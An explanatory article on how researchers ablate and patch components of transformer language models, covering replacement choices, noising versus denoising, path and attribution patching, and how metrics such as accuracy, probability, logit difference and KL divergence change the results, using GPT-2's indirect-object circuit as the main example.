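# Ablation and patching of neural network components, and why their effects depend on what is measured

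## What does it mean to ablate or patch part of a network?

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding out what the components of a trained neural network do. A component can be a whole layer, a single neuron or something in between. In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, and measures what the network loses. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the output with one that the same component produced on a different input, and measures how the network's answer changes. Both methods are widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

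The reasoning behind ablation comes from neuroscience. Since Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century, researchers have inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do without it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., who developed severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability, groups ablation with these lesion studies. Experiments are easier on a network, because a few lines of code can undo an ablation or run the network on the same sentence with and without a component, neither of which is possible with a brain lesion.

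### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and every later component reads from it and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all the outputs so far.

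Each layer of the model contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which both add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, reads from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head computes the weights by matching a query from its own position against a key from each position it can read, so one head can change where another head attends by changing its query. MLP blocks, which some papers call feed-forward blocks, process each position separately. They pass the vector at that position through a layer of neurons and add the result back.

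After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Newer models differ from this picture in some details. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that most now handle word order inside the attention heads instead of adding it to the token vectors, and that many use a gated kind of MLP block. But each component's output is still one term in a sum, which makes these experiments natural because a researcher can swap that term without changing anything computed before it. Later components then read the altered stream and produce different outputs of their own. The whole change in the final output, called the total effect, therefore combines the component's own contribution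 (its direct effect) with the effects of those changes downstream.

### The metric is part of the definition

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write the basic quantity as follows. Let o be a component's normal output, õ the value that replaces it, and F some number computed from what the model puts out. Then

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

or in words, the metric of the altered model minus the metric of the intact model. The "do" is notation from causal inference, and it means that the experimenter forces the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If õ is zero or an average, the experiment is an ablation. If õ comes from a run on another input, it is a patch.

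The formula can't be evaluated without F, the metric. The effect of removing a head is always an effect on a particular measurement, such as the probability of some word or the share of questions the model gets right. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric among the choices that interpretability studies often leave implicit, along with the replacement value and the set of inputs used as a reference.

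Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. They then removed units one at a time. Removing unit 3 cut overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Unit 3 is therefore among the most important units if F is overall accuracy, but the network does better without it if F is accuracy on fives. Removing unit 19 cut overall accuracy by 11.6 points, and only the per-digit scores show that the damage was by far the heaviest on the digit 1.

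A study's primary metric is the score used to judge success on the task. Any other measurement is a secondary metric. Here, overall accuracy is primary and accuracy on each digit is secondary.

### Three runs of the model

Activation patching needs a matched pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. The procedure has three runs:

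1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves the output of every component of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records its answer.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the output with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds normally.

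The patching effect is the metric in the patched run minus the metric in the corrupted run. If the metric is the probability of "Paris", and it is 2% in the corrupted run and 30% in the patched run, the effect is 28 percentage points. The component evidently carries information that distinguishes one landmark from the other. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component in turn to map where patching changes the metric.

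Researchers can also patch in the other direction, running the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt with one output taken from the Colosseum run and looking for damage instead of recovery. Putting clean outputs into a corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising.

The components that patching identifies depend on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs "The Colosseum is in" with different prompts. Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with which landmark it is. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that track the language, which may have nothing to do with landmarks. Patching can't detect components whose output is the same on both prompts. Ablation is less specific because it removes information about the landmark, the language and the grammar together,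 so a drop in the score could come from losing any of them.

### A worked case: indirect object identification

Much of the research on these methods uses one toy task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model sees "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, tiny by present standards.

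Even before any ablation, GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task varies with how it is measured. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. It gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%. The repeated name gets very little of the remainder, so most of it must go to the many other words that can follow "gave a book to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the paper's own set of IOI prompts.

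Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the behaviour, meaning a subset of components that together carry it out. It has 26 heads in seven classes. In the John and Mary sentence, the main ones work like this:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream, which signals that the name is a repeat.
- Induction heads also act at the second "John" and supply the same signal by a longer route. Previous-token heads in earlier layers have already marked the word after the first "John" (here "and") as following a "John". The induction heads attend to that mark.
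- S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". The S stands for the subject, John. They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and write it into the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads act at the final "to" as well. They attend to the earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".
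- Negative name mover heads attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name. Wang and colleagues guess that they hedge the model's bets, so that its mistakes cost less in training.

The seventh class, backup name movers, takes over only when someone ablates the regular ones.

Wang and colleagues searched for these heads by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, a finer version of patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. The replacement outputs came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and there is no right answer. They first patched only the direct route from each head to the logits. Replacing the outputs of three heads (the name movers) sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of two others (the negative name movers) raised it. They then looked for the heads that feed the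 name movers' queries, found four S-inhibition heads, and went back another step from there.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back in a run that otherwise lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats ablation as a test of necessity and patching from a clean run into a corrupted one as a test of sufficiency. Noising also tests necessity, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, because it takes something away from a working run. Neuroscientists similarly inactivate a brain region to see whether an animal can manage without it, and stimulate it to see whether they can induce the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which electrically stimulating one area of a monkey's auditory cortex pushed the animal's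 decisions in a sorting task towards the sound frequency that the stimulated site responded to.

Noising and denoising can identify different components, as a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either component breaks the completion, which shows that both are necessary. Denoising, with random words as the corrupted prompt, identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't recover the completion, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, but only because its saved output already contains the result of the earlier step.

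Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. If two components can each do the job alone, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but removing either one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, in general, neither the effect of a patch nor the effect of an ablation limits the size of the other. This is because patching depends on how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while ablation depends on how much it contributes on one. In one of the paper's constructions, patching any single component flips the answer, while ablating any single component moves the output only half as far as a flip requires.

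Passing both tests shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Jonas and Kording (2017) illustrate the difference in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They used a simulation of the chip in an old Atari console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one by one, checking each time whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, and by the test of necessity, those that stopped only Donkey Kong would count as "Donkey Kong transistors". But no transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and the games rely on different operations.

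Patching can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recounts a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changes the model's answer by sending a signal through a route that is normally dormant. The patch therefore seems to reveal a mechanism that the model does not use. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate what an intervention can establish with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing a layer's activity changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

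Wang and colleagues therefore needed a different kind of experiment to show that a head copies names, not just that it matters. They took the residual stream at a name, early in the model, and calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

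## How is the intervention carried out, and what replaces the original activation?

Wang and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. Using zeros, or the head's output on one other sentence, would have changed the measured effects. A researcher also has to decide whether to replace activations in a normal run or restore original activations in a corrupted one, and whether to carry out every intervention or estimate most of the effects from gradients.

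### What each replacement removes and adds

For a component with output o(x) on the current input x, the usual choices of the replacement õ are:

- Zero ablation sets õ = 0. It removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input. If later layers rely on that constant part, they now receive a stream unlike any they met in training.
- Mean ablation sets õ = E[o(X)], the average output over a reference set of inputs. The constant part stays, and only what varies between inputs goes. But the average may be a vector that no real input produces.
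- Resample ablation sets õ = o(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from the reference set. The replacement is a real output, but it brings the details of x′ with it.
- Optimal ablation sets õ = a\*, the constant that does the least damage on average. It also removes everything specific to x, and aims to add as little as possible.
- Gaussian noising corrupts the input instead of a component. It replaces the vector e of each key token with e + z, where z is random noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. This blurs the information without fully removing it, and the noise itself is foreign to the model.

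If x′ is a matched corrupted prompt instead of a random one, resampling a component is the same as noising it, and removes only what differs between the two prompts.

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. How much it matters whether zero or the average activation is used depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost on grammar tests under zero and mean ablation. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activation is almost zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language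 Models* (2026) also found little difference in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads most important for a set of school maths problems cut the score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of questions. The choice therefore seems to matter most in GPT-2, the model family used in much of the classic work, including the work on the IOI circuit.

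### The argument for optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do two kinds of damage. The first is deletion, the loss of information that later components would have used. Only this damage measures how important the component was. The second, which they call spoofing, is the insertion of false information. If a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about the Colosseum, the model may start to treat the Eiffel Tower prompt as a prompt about Rome. The inserted information may also contradict what the other components carry, so that later layers produce activations unlike any in training.

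They therefore ask how well the model could possibly do without the component, and choose the constant

a\* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X; o ← a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X; o ← a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

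Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace the activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input, either a fixed constant or a random draw from many constants. No constant does less damage than a\*, so no random draw can do less on average. Since a\* also carries no information about the input, any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

On this argument, spoofing accounts for most of the damage that the older methods measure. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson considered replacement from a matched prompt the best of the earlier methods, because it keeps so much of the prompt the same.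 The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from that method, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation can't remove all spoofing, because every possible replacement value may carry some information. The constant also has to be fitted again for each task and each set of ablated components, which rules it out for search methods that try thousands of sets. And if a component adds the same vector on every prompt of a task, both mean and optimal ablation will score it at zero, even if the model would fail without that vector, as zero ablation would show.

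### Corrupting a prompt with noise or with another word

Meng and colleagues introduced Gaussian noising in a 2022 study of factual recall. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored clean outputs in one place at a time to see which brought back "Paris". In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this with token replacement, which swaps the subject for another, as in the Colosseum prompt.

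One experiment compared noise with token replacement in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject, had an effect that peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise but hardly peaked under token replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. The noise results alone would therefore give much stronger support to the claim that the model recalls facts in a narrow band of layers. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper result.

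On the IOI task, they corrupted the second "John" and patched one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers and only two S-inhibition heads, but it did detect one of the two duplicate-token heads, which token replacement had missed. Noise also made another head that detects duplicates look harmful, although it helps on clean prompts. That head is in the first layer and reads the noisy token vectors directly.

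Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the mechanism they wanted to study. On clean prompts, the name mover heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average. Under noise, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. The heads behaved normally under token replacement, which produces another valid IOI sentence with the names' roles swapped.

An even split could result from the missing information about which name repeats, so their next test is more informative. They restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally supply that information. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this raised the logit difference to 1.04 under token replacement but only to 0.49 under noise, so the noise had evidently damaged something else as well.

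Which word was corrupted also mattered. When the first two names were changed instead of the second "John", almost every technique detected all three name movers.

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used Gaussian noising much recently, partly because a slightly lower noise level can leave the model able to recover the right answer. Li and Janson repeated the factual-recall experiment with an optimised constant in place of the noisy subject, this time restoring attention layers at the end of the prompt. The best window, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. In this case noise had made the peak less distinct instead of exaggerating it, so no simple correction will make the old results match the new ones.

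### Activations the model never produces

Zhang and Nanda's suspicion is an instance of a general objection to these methods. Training shapes a network's behaviour only on activations that real inputs produce. If an intervention creates activations outside that range, the result may show how the network fails in an unusual state rather than how it normally works. Partly for this reason, Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement, in which both prompts are ordinary text.

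Even patching can produce activations that no natural input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' activations on natural inputs always fall on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Replacing a component's whole output avoids this problem at the component itself, but that output and the rest of the residual stream may still form a combination that no real prompt produces.

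Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and "pernicious" if it sends the signal through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' counterexample. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell the two apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

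Measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones failed to identify the misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did. Liu and Chen's own test restricts neurons downstream of the patch to the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the result disappears. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons out of their range, but not reliably when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

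In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% in one setting. In that setting, Liu and Chen had trained an intervention to change the answer without using the directions that carry the genuine signal. This problem therefore looks small for ordinary patches in the older models, though the test would miss the subtler pathways. It is more serious for interventions found by optimisation.

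### Why noising and denoising can disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show that noising a clean run and denoising a corrupted one are not symmetric. Components A and B feed C, and only C directly affects the answer. In the AND circuit, C is on only if A and B are both on. In the OR circuit, C is on if either one is on. All three components are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run, and the metric is the value of C. The table shows how the metric changes when each component is patched alone.

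| Patched component | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND circuit's inputs behave like the attention head in the Nobel Peace Prize example, and the OR circuit's inputs behave like a redundant pair. In a model that contained both circuits, the AND inputs would rank highest under noising and the OR inputs lowest, and denoising would reverse the order.

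Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a version that covers the cases in between. Let F(p, q) be the metric when the model runs on prompt p but one component's output comes from prompt q. Then

noising effect = F(clean, clean) − F(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = F(corrupted, clean) − F(corrupted, corrupted)

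The interaction is the first effect minus the second, and it measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. For input A, it is +1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit. If the contributions of A and B were additive, the interaction would be zero and the two methods would agree.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction. The limit depends on how much the component's output differs between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and how far the later layers depart from linearity. Noising and denoising should therefore give similar results when the prompts are closely matched. The measured correlations fit this prediction. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by noising and denoising correlated at 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.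 On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

The disagreements between noising and denoising follow the structure of the IOI circuit. One name mover has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, adding 2.575 to the logit difference. Noising the same head lowers it by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect, because the head adds much less when the rest of the model is already running on the clean prompt. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one does by denoising effect. These heads come early in a chain, and restoring one of them does little while the rest of the chain is processing a sentence with no repeated name.

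Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both a noising and a denoising search and comparing the results. They classify a connection that only noising detects as part of an AND gate, one that only denoising detects as part of an OR gate, and one that both detect as additive. The two searches need equally strict thresholds, or additive connections are misclassified. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the task needed together. But the sign of an interaction alone doesn't show what a component does, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions both for the early heads in the IOI chain and for the negative name movers, which lower the correct answer's logit.

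### Patching several layers at once

Interactions also explain why patching a group of components can give a different result from patching each one and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the factual-recall experiment, where Meng and colleagues had restored whole windows of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, they compared the peak from each window with the peak from the summed effects of its layers:

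| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

No layer stood out much when patched alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why patching a window of layers together has an extra effect. The layers may jointly compute something that none of them computes alone, as in an AND circuit. Or restoring the whole window may prevent corrupted information from re-entering between restored layers. A peak therefore reflects the effect of restoring the whole window and can't be attributed to any one layer in it, and they advise trying single layers first.

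A joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the single effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals this sum plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. On IOI, noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model a little when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised, which patching single heads could not have revealed.

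### Path patching

Ordinary patching replaces a component's output for every later component, while path patching replaces it for only one chosen component. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To patch the path from head A to head B, the researcher subtracts A's current output from B's input and adds A's output from the other prompt. Every other component still receives A's original output.

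Path patching distinguishes structures that look the same under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A or B changes the answer in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

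When patching paths, denoising only has to restore a cut through the circuit, while noising has to leave the whole circuit clean. In the Nobel Peace Prize circuit, denoising restores the answer with only two clean paths, from "Nobel" to the head that copies it and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes on a correct signal by itself. If the researcher instead noises everything outside the circuit, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

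The drawback is cost, since the number of pairs of components grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### Attribution patching

Even ordinary patching can take too much compute, because it requires a separate run of the model for every component on every pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

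Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with output o on the clean prompt and o′ on the corrupted one, the estimate is

ΔF ≈ (o′ − o) · ∂F/∂o

The estimated effect of a patch is the change it would make to a component's output, multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes with that output in the clean run. If a patch would move a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.7, and the metric rises by 3 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Running the network once on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the gradients for every component.

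The method needs a metric that changes smoothly, which accuracy does not. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 3.56 logits, the average for GPT-2 small on IOI. A slight change to any head will shift that lead slightly, but accuracy on that prompt will stay at 1. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero, and so is the estimate for every component, including those whose removal would flip the answer. Where the two names tie exactly, accuracy jumps and has no gradient. Researchers have to search with a metric such as the logit difference or the log-probability of the right answer, then run real patches to measure the effect on accuracy. The search may miss components that matter for accuracy but have little effect on the search metric.

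Attribution patching can fail even with a smooth metric. KL divergence from the intact model's output is at its minimum, zero, in the intact run. Its gradient there is also zero, so attribution patching from that run would score every component at zero.

Even with a suitable metric, the estimate assumes that the model responds linearly between o and o′. Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways in which this assumption hides important components. In the first, a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, so a small change to its query has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though the full patch might move the attention elsewhere. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only after that step. In the second, a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the two effects are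 +5 and −4.5, the true total is 0.5, and an error of about 11% in the second number is enough to make the estimate zero. They fix this by repeating the calculation with the gradient through one layer at a time removed, which disturbs the cancellation, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

Chen and colleagues find that gradient estimates under noising miss every input to an OR gate, whereas a search that removes connections one by one will usually keep one of them. The search keeps one because the second input becomes necessary once the first is gone.

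Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on IOI, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one duplicate-token head on IOI by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit made from attribution patching's top 20 heads would omit it.

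Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the later part of the network responds to the patch, rather than to curvature in the patched component's own response. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = o′ − o and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. When they split the patch into five smaller steps and corrected each one, the error on IOI in GPT-2 small fell from 18% to 3%. The correction helped much less on factual recall, where the error in Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 53% to 49%. They also compared the size of the correction with the size of the original estimate to flag results that need checking. In Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components.

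*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that accurately predict the effects of patching in activations from another prompt predict the effects of replacing activations with zero much less accurately. One likely reason is that zero is often further from the component's normal output, which makes the methods' linear approximation less accurate.

Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching to rank all the components by estimated effect, then carry out real patches from the top of the list down. This removes false alarms with little compute, but a component with an estimate near zero may never be tested. To limit that risk, they also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to statistically bound how large a missed effect could be.

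## What do accuracy, probability, logit difference and KL divergence each measure?

The common metrics all start from the model's logits, but they use different parts of them, so they register different effects of an ablation or a patch. Write ℓᵢ for the logit of token i. The softmax function turns it into the probability

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a correct token r and a chosen wrong token w, the usual metrics are:

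- Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which ℓᵣ is the highest logit. It ignores the size of the lead. Some studies, such as *Circuit Condensation* (2026), compare the correct token only with a short list of alternatives, which is a lower bar than beating the whole vocabulary.
- Probability is pᵣ. It ignores how the wrong tokens share the rest.
- Log probability is log pᵣ, or ℓᵣ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). It holds the same information on a scale of ratios, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.
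- Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next, usually across a whole text. Its exponential is the perplexity. On one prompt with one correct answer, the loss is just the log probability with its sign reversed. Over a long text, the average can hide a large change on a few tokens.
- Logit difference is ℓᵣ − ℓ_w, which also equals log(pᵣ/p_w). It ignores every other token.
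- KL divergence compares the intact model's probabilities p with the altered model's probabilities q, as Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It ignores which answer is correct.

In patching experiments, researchers usually normalise the logit difference (LD):

normalised LD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

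A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean run's logit difference. The score can exceed 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that lower the correct answer's logit.

### One prediction and three ablations

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", and the intact model gives them logits of 4, 1 and 0. The correct token is "Mary", and the logit difference is its logit minus the logit of "John". The table shows each metric after three different ablations.

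| Run | Logits | Top answer correct | Probability | Log probability | Logit difference | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4, 1, 0 | yes | 0.94 | −0.07 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablation A | 2, 1.5, 0 | yes | 0.57 | −0.55 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Ablation B | 2, −1, 0 | yes | 0.84 | −0.17 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Ablation C | 6, 1, 0 | yes | 0.99 | −0.01 | 5 | 0.07 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, even though ablation A nearly eliminates the lead of "Mary" over "John". The other metrics all reflect this drop.

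Ablation B lowers the logits of both names by 2. The logit difference stays at 3, although the probability of "Mary" falls by 9 percentage points and that of "the" rises from 2% to 11%. A component that raises all names equally doesn't help the model choose between them, and Zhang and Nanda consider it an advantage that the logit difference excludes such components from the IOI circuit. But a researcher who wants to know why the model predicts "Mary" at all would miss a component that matters by using the logit difference.

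One remedy is to compare the correct answer with more than one alternative. For multiple-choice questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit minus the change in the average logit of all the options. It also checks whether the correct option ranks first. For the three tokens here, the logit measure is −1.5 for ablation A and −0.67 for ablation B, so it detects both.

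Ablation C removes something that was suppressing "Mary", as ablating a negative name mover might. The prediction improves, but the KL divergence is 0.07, the same as for ablation B, because KL measures how much the output changes and not whether the prediction gets better or worse.

KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first, because the terms in its sum are weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. For ablation A, it is 0.34 with the intact model's distribution first and 0.54 with the ablated model's first.

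### Where probability and logit difference disagree

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of metric matters in real models. They returned to the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, but now at every token position. Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model recalls a fact while processing the subject's last token, so Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that token and divided the sum by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

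| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The two columns use the same patches and differ only in the metric. With token replacement, the probability results strongly support the idea that the last subject token is special, while the logit difference results give it little support. With noise, the middle tokens even account for more of the effect on logit difference.

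The shape of the softmax function probably explains part of this gap. Raising the correct answer's logit by 2, with the others fixed, increases its probability from 27% to 73%, but the same change takes a probability of 0.1% only to 0.7%, and one of 99% to 99.9%. In a corrupted run, the correct answer usually starts near zero, where a modest increase in its logit barely changes its probability. Measuring probability therefore highlights positions that can raise the logit a long way by themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that plots based on probability look too sharp for this reason.

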